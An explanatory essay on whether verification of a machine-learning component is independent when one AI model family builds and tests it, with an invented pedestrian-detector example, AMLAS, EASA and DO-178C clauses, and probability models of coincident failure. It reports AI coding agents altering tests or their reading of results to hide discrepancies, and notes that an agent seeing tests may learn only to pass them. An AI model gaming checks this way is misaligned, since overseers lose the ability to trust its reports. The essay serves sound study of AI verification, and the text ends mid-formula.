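# Can verification be independent when one AI model family builds and tests a machine-learning component?

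## What independent verification is for, and how one model family can weaken it

A machine-learning component is a trained model that performs one function inside a larger system. In a driverless car, one might find traffic signs in camera images and pass their positions to the software that plans the route and applies the brakes. Developers collect images, attach the right answer (a label) to each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. They don't write down what a sign looks like. The data define much of what a written specification would define in ordinary software, so a gap in the data tends to become a gap in what the component can do.

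Before the car goes on the road, its makers have to convince somebody else that it is safe enough. In many industries they do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example for a stop-sign detector. The detector must correctly find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres. They translate this into a threshold on a standard accuracy measure, then list the levels of rain, fog, glare and damage at which the detector must meet it. A component's operating domain is the full range of conditions in which it must work.

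Verification means checking that the finished component meets its stated requirements. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes the simplest method, in which the checker feeds test cases to the trained model and compares the outputs with predefined expected results. The test oracle is whatever decides the right answer for a test, which can be a label, an assertion in a test program, a reference program or a judge. Developers train and tune the component on development data, and the checker tests it on verification data that the developers never see. Verification is easily confused with "validation", which has two meanings. According to the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, validation in machine learning means the developers' own frequent checks during training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment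 of whether a system serves its users.

One reason to keep verification data separate from training data is that a model can score well on images it trained on without having learned anything general. An older reason for independent verification is that builders test a system against their own understanding of it, so their tests miss whatever that understanding leaves out. NASA's software handbook reports that problems surfaced well into operations on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives uncovered serious ones. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), offers a rule of thumb that an assessor who finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

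Safety frameworks for machine learning apply this idea by requiring that verification be independent of development. The main ones are AMLAS, the York method that Paterson and colleagues set out, and the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that give confidence in a trained component. Both date from a time when one group of people built a component and another group checked it. A generating model, an AI model that produces data, labels, code or tests for a component, can now do both jobs.

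### A pedestrian detector that one agent builds and tests

In an invented example, a carmaker asks an AI agent, a language model that can write files and run programs, for a component that detects pedestrians in images from a front camera. The carmaker supplies a one-sentence requirement: the component shall detect any pedestrian on or beside the planned path, within 60 metres, in 95% of frames. The agent expands this into detailed requirements on distance, weather, lighting and kinds of pedestrian. It generates street images, labels them, writes the training code and trains the component. Then it generates new test images, writes the test cases and pass criteria, runs the tests and reports a detection rate of 98%.

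Suppose the agent's breakdown covers people who stand, walk and run, but omits people who kneel beside a parked car to change a wheel. This is a blind spot, a class of inputs that a builder or checker tends to omit or get wrong. The training images contain no kneeling people, and the component learns to detect them in only one frame in ten. The test images contain none either, so the measured detection rate is still 98%, and testing on another hundred thousand images of the same kind would give the same result. Road experience might not expose the fault quickly. If one pedestrian in 200 is kneeling, the true rate across all pedestrians is 97.6%, still comfortably above the requirement. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases for this sort of reason, and to come from "an adversarial mindset". In this example, the model that had already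 omitted kneeling people was also responsible for listing the difficult cases.

Much of this arrangement already exists. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten tasks that involved interpreting satellite, aerial and radar data. Working for at most 12 hours without human input, an agent built models that beat the best published result on all ten. On a land-cover task with six labelled images, the agent trained a model, used it to label the unlabelled images, trained a new model on those labels, and repeated this for eight generations. People kept control of the checking. A sealed program scored each attempt on images the agent could not see and returned only the score, and the final model was graded once on a hidden test set. The scores also helped the agent build much better models. When the researchers withheld them, the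 average result on the land-cover task fell from 59.0 to 37.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the true map.

In other work the generating model supplies the test too. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, a project at Meta, had the language model Kimi-K2.6 write questions about computer-science papers, along with reference answers and marking schemes. The same model checked the questions, marked a smaller model's answers while that model trained on them, and marked the trained model on held-out questions from the generated collections. On the harder of two test sets the smaller model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.63. No question appeared in both training and test. But if Kimi-K2.6 has a mistaken idea of a good answer, training would push the smaller model towards the mistake and the test would reward it. (For a companion experiment on legal reasoning, the team used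 an outside benchmark.)

The closest commercial parallel is the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving, "all fueled by the same underlying AI". Waymo knows the hazard, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the Critic is meant to stop the Driver "grading its own homework". Neither post reports how often the Driver and Critic miss the same event. Waymo also has other kinds of checks. A separate layer in the car tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and the company holds that nothing substitutes for real autonomous miles.

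### Four senses of independence

A 1993 National Academies report called independence the most misunderstood feature of independent verification. The word is confusing partly because it covers several things.

Organisational independence means that people or organisations other than the developers do the checking, which protects the checkers from pressure to pass the product. NASA divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means the checkers use their own expertise, managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and financial independence means the money comes from outside the development organisation.

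Information independence means one side cannot see the other's work. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply it in both directions. The checker writes its tests from the specification before looking at the program, so the program cannot influence them. The builder sees the failures the tests uncover but never the tests themselves, because an AI agent that can see a test may learn only to pass the test.

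Data independence means the verification images are a separate sample from the development images. It guards against a component that has memorised its training set.

Failure independence means that the builder and checker fail on the same inputs no more often than expected from their separate error rates. A coincident failure occurs when two programs, or a builder and a checker, fail on the same input.

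An auditor can confirm organisational, information and data independence from contracts, access records and file lists, but failure independence concerns behaviour and has to be measured. The pedestrian example shows that the first three can hold without the fourth. Suppose the carmaker hires an outside test house with its own managers and budget. The test house never sees the agent's images, code or notes. It generates 50,000 new images by licensing the same AI model and giving it the same one-sentence requirement. The model again produces a breakdown with people who stand, walk and run. Every contract and access record is in order and no image appears in both sets, but neither set includes a kneeling person.

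Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that, in software security, two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent, and so meet the usual standard, yet share blind spots because they license the same model or adapt models from the same base. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a particular pair, because the same checker may be independent of one builder and correlated with another. The argument is sound, but it shows only that this can happen. The wider claim is that models of common origin fail together when they build, defend and attack software, and Ghanem labels it a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across all three roles. The outside test house is also still useful, because it has its own budget and can photograph real people changing real wheels.

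### Where one blind spot can enter both sides

The kneeling person was missing because of a single misreading at the start. The same fault could have entered at any of six points, and correcting one would not stop it from entering at the others.

| Point of entry | What happens in building | What happens in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirement | The breakdown of "pedestrian" covers upright people only | The test plan rests on the same breakdown |
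| Choosing scenes | No training scene shows a roadside repair | No test scene shows one |
| Rendering scenes | The image generator draws kneeling people more clearly than a real camera would show them | The test images have the same unrealistic clarity |
| Labelling | The person blends into the car and gets no label, so the component learns to ignore the shape | The test image lacks the label too, so a miss counts as correct |
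| Writing expected answers | The training code discards people on the kerb side of a parked car | The test case expects no detection there |
| Judging results | A model reviewing early errors dismisses low, dark shapes as noise | The same model dismisses the failed tests as bad images |

Choosing scenes and rendering them are separate tasks, though they are easy to confuse. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model for simulation. It generates matching camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data, and engineers can request a scene in words; the published examples include a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. A human engineer who thinks of a kneeling mechanic can therefore add that scene with one line of text, but the generator still determines what the mechanic looks like in both the training and test images.

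Records of AI agents' work show several of these faults in ordinary programming. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs for calculating how structures bend and move, which agents had submitted as finished but which failed an outside benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. One agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the code and the expected results, so the code passed the agent's own tests but failed four of the five outside checks. Gaps in the choice of tests were much more common, appearing in 182 programs (73.1%). In 30 cases, the agent found a discrepancy and changed the test, or its reading of the result, instead of the program. These figures have two limits: they cover only failed programs, so they do not measure how often agents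 go wrong, and they rely on language models to sort the failures into categories.

### How builder and checker come to fail together

Two mechanisms can produce coincident failures, and they call for different remedies. One is carried-over context, where the checker depends on the builder because it has seen the builder's work or reasoning. Everything already in a language model's session influences the text it produces next. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) use the term "error propagation" for what happens when faulty code is already in the session and the tests the model then writes tend to treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

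Shared difficulty makes a builder and checker dependent because they find the same inputs hard, even if they never communicate. Two students at different schools may both fail the last exam question because it is the hardest. Similarly, a kneeling figure against a dark car is hard for almost any observer. AI models can also share gaps in experience if they learned from the same pictures and texts. Ghanem argues in terms of probability that a model tends to produce flaws it rates as likely to be right, so it also tends to let them pass.

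The strength of each mechanism depends on how closely the builder and checker are related. For people, this depended mainly on which team each person worked in. For generated code, choices of model, programming language and prompt take the place of separate teams, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Most cases fall into one of four degrees of relatedness.

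- One model in one session. The agent writes the tests with its own code, notes and requirements breakdown in view, so both mechanisms operate at full strength.
- The same model in a fresh session. Carried-over context disappears, provided nobody passes along the earlier breakdown or summary. Shared difficulty remains, because the model is identical.
- Two models of one family. A model family is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or much of their training data. Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic, each adapted from one foundation model, belong here. Their differences may remove some common blind spots.
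- Models of different families. This is the widest separation available between two AI models, though the gap is narrower than the company names suggest. Ghanem notes that models from rival vendors typically learned from overlapping public data.

The last step on this scale does not automatically improve the checking. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small software services and compared three sets of tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the services, and the tests it wrote for its own code caught 85.1% of the faults on average. In a fresh session with extra computing effort, the same model caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, from another company, also worked in a fresh session and caught 85.1%. Because the experiment compared only one pair of models, it cannot separate a difference of family from a difference of skill. Claude had also written every service correctly, so the experiment measured how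 much its tests left out. It could not show whether a second family would catch a misreading that the first had built into its code.

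## What AMLAS, EASA and aviation software rules require

Whether the outside test house in the pedestrian example counts as an independent checker depends first on the wording of the rules. A carmaker could follow AMLAS directly. EASA's guidance is for aviation, but its clauses on test data are more specific than those in AMLAS and also make sense for a street camera. Both documents draw on DO-178C, a standard regulators accept as a basis for approving ordinary aircraft software.

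### How AMLAS separates building from checking

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version of the method. It uses "shall" to mark required elements, while numbered notes and examples only clarify. Some of the most relevant advice here is in the notes, so it is not required.

Activity 7 requires three data sets: development data, internal test data and verification data. The developers use the internal test data to compare candidate models and choose one. No one runs the chosen model on the verification data until the developers consider it fit for release.

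Unlike the developers, the people who gather verification data try to test the component "to breaking point". According to Hawkins and colleagues, this takes "a different mindset", one that looks for realistic ways to make the component fail. Data from normal driving rarely combine several difficulties, such as full-beam headlights in fog, a wet and icy road, and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A good verification set may include that combination because it still lies within the operating domain.

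Developers must not learn what the verification data contain, so that they have to address a whole class of failures and not just the examples in the test. Suppose the data include a photograph of a man kneeling beside a red van, and the developers learn that the component missed him. They could add that photograph to the training data, or try one model after another until one happened to detect him. The component would then pass, but it might still miss a woman kneeling beside a white car.

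Using the same model to generate both the developers' and the test house's images weakens this protection without breaking the rule. The developers never see the test house's images, but they have the same model and the same one-sentence requirement, so they can generate any number of nearly equivalent images and train on those.

In Activity 8, the developer checks whether all three data sets are good enough. To check completeness, the developer lists the ways in which inputs vary and looks for combinations with no examples. For example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. The check might show that the data lack a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. But it finds gaps only along the dimensions that somebody has listed. The agent's breakdown had no entry for kneeling, so the data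 could include plenty of images for every listed combination and still have a gap for kneeling.

For accuracy, Activity 8 lists evidence that a developer can combine, including a review of the collection process, expert checks on samples, and diversity of data sources, which is meant to avoid systematic errors. An earthquake detector, for instance, should use several sensors in several places, so that a drifting sensor stands out. A developer who takes all their data from one generating model has no such diversity, but could argue that the other kinds of evidence are enough.

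Activity 13 contains the main independence requirement, that all verification activities "shall be sufficiently independent" of development. Under Note 31, the degree of independence should match how critical the component is. Independence starts with the data, for example whether the data sets come from one hospital or several. The engineers may then also need to be separated into different teams or organisations. The hospital example is similar to the problem of a common generator, because two data sets from one hospital share its scanners, patients and diagnostic habits, however carefully the staff keep the files apart. Note 32 repeats the rule on secrecy.

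The checker also keeps a verification log of the tests, the reasons for them, and the steps taken to keep verification data from the development team. In the safety case, this log supports claim G5.2, that the verification was independent of the development. Most of its required content is evidence of information and data independence, which the test house could supply in full. Activity 7 requires a second log, for decisions about generating data. This log should show that one model produced both sets of images, but Activity 13 gives a reviewer no guidance on what to conclude from that.

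In the 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues drop the word "sufficiently" and call it imperative that verification be independent of development. Their sections on data and verification have no counterpart to Note 31 and its scale from separate data to separate organisations. They also give a narrow reason for independence, which is to avoid data leakage, where information about the test reaches the developers or the training data. An agent that generates its test images after training causes no such leakage, as long as it doesn't retrain.

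However, the new version adds a claim, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in its operating context. The earlier version left that point to the verification log. The intent of "any pedestrian" includes somebody changing a wheel, so neither the agent's test images nor the test house's would satisfy G5.9. A reviewer would still have to think of that person to notice the gap. Paterson and colleagues suggest a source for such ideas in the stop-sign example, where the team asks domain experts which combinations of conditions have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems.

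According to a footnote, the method mainly concerns traditional machine-learning components, such as image classifiers, and not generative models. The pedestrian detector is a traditional component even if a generative model supplied all its data, so the method still covers it.

### EASA's objectives for data and learning

EASA's most detailed guidance so far is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is written for "applicants", the companies that seek approval, and covers components that assist people or team up with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Each objective has a code, and many come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods that could satisfy them.

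Objective DM-06 divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The training and validation sets both serve the training process and together roughly match AMLAS's development data. The test set is the nearest equivalent to AMLAS's verification data. The applicant uses it to check the trained model, and again to check the version that runs on the final hardware. All three sets must meet independence requirements that the applicant writes down in advance.

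Under EASA's DM-07, the applicant verifies the data at every stage. For safety-related applications, the test data should be independent, meaning it has "no common data point" with the training and validation data. Consecutive frames from one video, split between the training and test sets, would meet that definition, as would new test images from the generator that made the training set. EASA adds that more critical applications should have stricter requirements for the independence of the test data, but doesn't specify them in this passage.

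According to the next sentence of the guidance, test data should "ideally" come from the real world, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for example to represent flight at or beyond an aircraft's normal limits. This is a much stronger objection to the pedestrian example. "Ideally" allows some exceptions, but a carmaker that generated every test image would have to explain why it couldn't use photographs of real pedestrians.

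EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models. A surrogate is trained to closely imitate a slower or more computationally demanding model, such as a detailed physical simulation. The original model may produce all the data, including the test data. This is reasonable because a surrogate is correct when it agrees with the original model. The applicant has to record how accurate the original model is and address the extra uncertainty. A pedestrian detector has to be correct about real streets, so the exception does not justify a test set that comes entirely from an image generator.

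Under DM-07, applicants should also identify various errors, including those "introduced by collecting data from a single source". EASA also describes ways to judge completeness. One, which resembles the AMLAS method, divides the range of inputs into boxes and counts the examples in each. EASA concedes that the work usually needs extensive expert judgement, because reliable data on how often things happen in operation is hard to get. Another method compares the training set with the test set to see whether one represents the other. Two sets from the same generator would do very well on that comparison because they would have the same gaps.

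Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how far performance in operation can differ from performance in development. It has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where G is the gap between the two error rates, ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ limits the chance that the guarantee fails. For large neural networks, EASA notes, such bounds are often too loose to help unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. A large test set can give tighter ones, and a generating model makes large test sets cheap. With a million test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of this kind, puts the true detection rate within about 0.16 percentage points of the measured 98%, with 99% confidence. But the calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the component will meet. The true rate on the street in the example,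 97.6%, is outside that range.

EASA also warns that correcting the data or changing the training after a poor test result can invalidate the test set and create a need for a new independent one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, says that an applicant may evaluate several models on the test set, but must control this carefully or the performance guarantees no longer hold. A model that generates images can produce a new test set in an afternoon. The new images would stop a developer from tuning the component to the old ones, but they would omit the same things.

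Robustness testing under LM-13 could expose a blind spot that the requirements share with the data, because it includes "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but might disrupt the component. This explicitly allows a checker to test the component on people whom the requirements left out. The development process that Cima and colleagues describe ends its work on data with a step called "independent data and learning verification", which confirms that the developers used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements. If the requirements omit kneeling people, however, data that match the requirements will still pass this step.

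EASA's proportionality tables set how strictly an applicant must meet each objective, based on the component's assurance level, which reflects how serious its failure would be, and on how much the AI does without people. At the strictest grade, the applicant must satisfy the objective "with independence". At lower grades, the applicant must satisfy it without that requirement, or may choose whether to satisfy it. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning at the highest assurance levels, which are A and B for aircraft equipment, citing limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the harder objectives.

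### Aviation rules still in preparation

Issue 2 is a step towards binding rules, whose wording could differ. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07 (a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft open to public comment). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, by 10 September 2026, the comment period had closed but EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. In its short summary of the first proposal, EASA promises to maintain the current level of safety, but the summary is too general to address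 independence or synthetic data.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and opened it to comment for ten weeks. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI, and systems that run with little or no human involvement. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is responsible for an industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, that is intended to supply more of the practical detail. The group was still writing the standard when EASA issued the 2024 guidance, and EASA planned to use the group's progress to complete the means of compliance.

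### The person other than the developer

In DO-178C, independence means a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, someone other than the item's developer must check it, though a tool may replace that person where it achieves the equivalent of the human check.

With an AI agent, the result depends on who counts as the developer. Suppose Anna, an engineer at the carmaker, has the agent build the detector, and her colleague Ben has the same agent test it. If the agent is a tool, Anna is the developer and Ben is a different person, so the definition is satisfied. If the developer is whoever made the design decisions, the agent did most of the developer's work and is now checking that work itself. The definition doesn't obviously allow this second reading, because an agent is not a person, but it is closer to the purpose of independence, which is to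 bring in a different understanding of the problem. Ben contributes that only if he reads the requirement himself, questions how the agent broke it down, or observes a street in person.

The provision for tools doesn't settle the matter either. It would allow the agent to do Ben's checking if the result were equivalent to a human check, and the carmaker would need to show that it is. Aviation has an established procedure for showing that a tool is good enough.

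### Whether a qualified generator could replace an independent check

DO-178C requires that procedure, called tool qualification, when a tool removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do it. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

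DO-178C classifies tools by the harm they could do. Tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators, can insert an error. Tools that automate verification can only fail to detect one, so their requirements are lighter, although these rise if the tool's results also justify skipping other work. For the most critical software, a code generator needs the strictest of five qualification levels, while a simple testing tool may need only the lightest.

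The generating model in the pedestrian example falls under both headings. It can insert an error into the detector through its training images, and its test images determine whether anyone finds that error.

To qualify a tool, the user writes down what it must do in its intended setting and then shows that it does so. At the stricter levels, the tool's makers must also supply evidence about its requirements, design, code and testing. This process suits a tool that reports which lines of a program a test has run, because the right answer is exact and easy to check. A large generative model is a poor fit for the stricter levels because it learned its behaviour from data and has no detailed design in which an assessor could trace how it represents a pedestrian's appearance.

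AMLAS and EASA each have a provision that might bring the generator under similar control. AMLAS allows simulators where real samples are impossible to gather, and its examples of verification evidence include driving scenes from a generative neural network. Under Note 18, developers should record a simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection and check the simulator. The simulator might also need a separate approval process, similar to tool qualification. For a generating model, the configuration would have to include at least the model version, the prompts and the random settings. Hawkins and colleagues add in Activity 8 that users must identify the gaps between simulation and reality and demonstrate that these do not matter for safety, which would be a relevant but demanding test for an image generator.

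EASA's objective LM-03 requires the applicant to document the "credit" sought from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Seeking credit means relying on something as evidence in place of other work. It is unclear whether the training environment includes a model that generates the training data. A narrow reading, which follows the description in the preceding objective, LM-02, covers the computers and software that run the training. A wider reading would also cover a model that supplied every image and label, since an error in that data affects the component at least as much as a fault in the training software.

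Suppose the carmaker does try to qualify the generator. Experts examine 5,000 of its street scenes and find that every person looks realistic and has a correct label. This is useful evidence about rendering and labelling, two of the ways a fault can enter both sides. If the sample is large and the experts are careful, it could reasonably reduce the need to check every image. But the experts could approve all 5,000 scenes without noticing that nobody in them is kneeling, because an omission leaves no faulty image to find. To test for omissions, the carmaker would still need a source independent of the model, perhaps real traffic footage or accident records, to provide a list of what the scenes should contain.

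Qualification gives confidence in a tool for a stated use, but it doesn't show that two uses of the tool will fail on different inputs. A generator that omits only one class of pedestrian in a thousand might be good enough to make training data, or to make test data for a component that somebody else built. If it makes both for the same component, the test data will omit the same class as the training data.

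Qualifying a generator is most convincing when people write the list of scenes and the generator only draws them, because its users can then state exactly what it must do and compare the results with photographs. If the generator also decides which scenes a detector should be given, qualifying it cannot replace an independent check. Under EASA's 2026 paper, however, independent verification of a tool's outputs can remove the need to qualify the tool.

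### The pedestrian detector, clause by clause

The table covers both the agent's own testing and the outside test house. The aviation clauses apply by analogy.

| Clause | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS Activity 7: three data sets | Met, if the agent sets aside some early images as internal test data | Partly met. The component cannot have memorised the test images, but no set shows a kneeling person |
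| AMLAS Activity 7: a different mindset for verification data | Unclear. A fresh session with instructions to find failures might be enough, or the passage might require a separate human team | Not met. Neither the agent nor the test house looked beyond people who stand, walk or run |
| AMLAS Activity 7 and Note 32: hiding verification data | Unclear for the agent. The test images did not exist during training, but developer and checker are the same. Met by the test house | Partly met. Developers cannot tune the component to particular test images, but can generate similar ones |
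| AMLAS Activity 13 and Note 31: sufficient independence | Unclear for the agent. Separate data might be enough for a minor component, but a pedestrian detector probably needs a separate team or organisation. Met by the test house | Not met. The same omission affects both sides |
| AMLAS claim G5.2 and the verification log | Unclear for the agent, for the same reasons. Met by the test house, which can document every step against exposure | Not met. The log can be accurate and the blind spot remain |
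| AMLAS claim G5.9 (2025): test data sufficient for the intent of the requirement | Not met. "Any pedestrian" includes people who kneel | Not met, though a reviewer may not notice |
| EASA DM-06 and DM-07: separate sets with no common data point | Met | Partly met, as for the three AMLAS data sets |
| EASA DM-07: test data ideally real | Unclear. "Ideally" could permit an all-synthetic set, or could require a good reason that the carmaker lacks. The surrogate exception does not apply | Not met. Nothing in the test comes from a real street |
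| EASA DM-07: errors from a single source | Unclear. The applicant might count each batch of images as a source, or EASA might count the generator as one | Not met. Both batches have the generator's omissions |
| EASA on repeated iteration: a new test set | Met. The agent can generate another at once | Partly met. New images prevent tuning to the old ones but leave the gap |
| EASA LM-03: qualifying the training environment | Unclear. The environment may mean only the training software and hardware, or may include the generator | Not met. Nobody has shown that the generator covers the operating domain |
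| EASA objectives to satisfy "with independence" | Unclear. If a separate person or firm is enough, the test house qualifies. If the checker must also use a different model, it does not | Not met |
| DO-178C: a person other than the developer | Unclear for the agent, which could count as a tool or as the developer. Met by the test house | Not met, unless its staff question the model's reading of the requirement |
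| DO-178C and DO-330: tool qualification | Not met. People rely on the model's output, and nobody has independently verified it or qualified the model | Not met. Qualification might catch bad images or labels, but could still miss the omission |

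## What probability theory says about shared failures

Whether any of these clauses achieves its purpose depends on how often the builder and checker go wrong on the same input, and none of them gives a way to calculate that. The mathematics comes from earlier work on making critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. By the 1980s, engineers hoped to do this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and running them side by side. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. A project could then claim very high reliability for the pair after testing each version to a modest standard.

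### Why separate teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this multiplication is unsafe even when the teams never communicate. In their model, the next input is random, and so is the program a team writes, since the same specification could lead to many programs. Let θ(x) (theta) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. θ(x) is near zero for easy inputs and high for hard ones.

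On one fixed input x, two separate teams both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)², so on that input the failures are independent. In operation nobody knows which input will come next, so the calculation has to average over all inputs, with more weight on the common ones. Writing E[ ] for that average, a single version fails with probability E[θ], and both versions fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

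P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only E[θ]², which leaves out the variance of θ. That variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally hard, which is very unlikely in a real task. Multiplying therefore underestimates the probability that both fail.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying these overall rates gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is 26%, the average of 16% (40% × 40%) under the first condition and 36% (60% × 60%) under the second.

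The error is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar. It can be much larger in software, where most inputs may be easy and a few very hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs. The most common input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the chance of failure on the other four ranges from 10% to 70%. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they fail together 0.37% of the time, around 110 times as often. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other has failed too rises from 0.58% to 64%, because the first failure is strong evidence of a hard input.

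A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent, since two excellent versions can still fail on the same few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered one spread of input difficulties that they thought reasonable, in which each version failed on two inputs in 10,000. With majority voting, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

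Eckhardt and Lee had to imagine the population of programs that a team might have written. A generating model makes this population almost real, because anyone can run the same prompt a thousand times and count how many of the resulting programs fail on x. In the extreme case where a model returned the same program every time, θ would be either 0 or 1 on every input. E[θ²] would then equal E[θ], so two versions would fail together as often as a single version fails.

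### Teams that use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θA(x) and θB(x), and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If, for every input, at least one of the methods is certain to succeed, the two versions never fail together, even though each may have faults.

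It is doubtful that anyone could count on this often. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from an experiment with human programmers, and a negative one in data from a study with deliberately inserted errors. In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues described the negative case as rather contrived. They considered a positive correlation likely in real projects and saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative one.

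Even with a positive covariance, two methods can be better than one. If two versions made by method A fail together as often as two made by method B, then a pair with one version from each will, on average, fail together no more often than either same-method pair. Without that condition, the mixed pair can be worse than two versions from the more reliable method, because the other method may be very different but also much less reliable.

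### From two programs to a builder and a checker

The same algebra applies to checking software as to building it. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies it to faults instead of inputs. A technique has some chance of missing each fault that a program might contain. If a project applies the same technique twice, the chance that both rounds miss a randomly chosen fault is the square of the average miss rate plus a variance. Faults that survive the first round tend to be hard for that technique to find, so the second round finds fewer than it would if the rounds were independent. With two different techniques, the extra term is again a covariance, which can be negative.

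Data from an earlier experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs illustrate this. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, taken from real faults they had seen at signalling contractors. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. On average, the readers missed 44% of that program's faults and the testers 49%. If the two methods missed faults independently, one round of each would leave 21.7% of the faults. The covariance between their miss rates was −0.0381, which lowers the figure to 17.9%, whereas two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3%. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.0040, and combining the methods had a smaller advantage.

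These figures are calculated from separate miss rates, because no reader and tester checked a program as a pair. With only eight faults in each program, the difference in sign could also be due to chance. Still, the data show that two ways of checking can miss quite different faults.

For a trained component, let θ(x) be the chance that development produces a component that fails on input x. Let ν(x) (nu) be the chance that the checker would miss a failure on x, perhaps because no test resembles it or because the test has a wrong label. If failure and miss are independent on each single input, an undetected failure on x has probability θ(x)ν(x). Averaging over the operating domain gives

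P(undetected failure) = E[θ]E[ν] + Cov(θ, ν)

In the pedestrian example, a kneeling person has a θ of about 0.9, because the component misses nine frames in ten, and a ν of almost 1, because none of the test images shows anyone kneeling. Both values are much lower for people who stand, walk or run, so the covariance is positive.

The averages weight each input by how often it occurs in use. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a technique can find many faults and still do little for reliability if those faults rarely cause failures.

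### When the checker has seen the builder's work

The last formula assumes that failure and miss are independent on any one input. That assumption can fail when the checker has seen the builder's work. Suppose it is unclear whether "beside the planned path" includes somebody standing behind a parked car, and the builder and the checker each guess wrong half the time. If the checker works from the requirement alone, it makes its own guess, and both are wrong a quarter of the time. If it first reads the builder's notes and adopts the builder's interpretation, both are wrong half the time, even though each one's error rate is unchanged.

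A third term accounts for this:

P(undetected failure) = E[θ]E[ν] + Cov(θ, ν) + E[Cov(failure, miss | x)]

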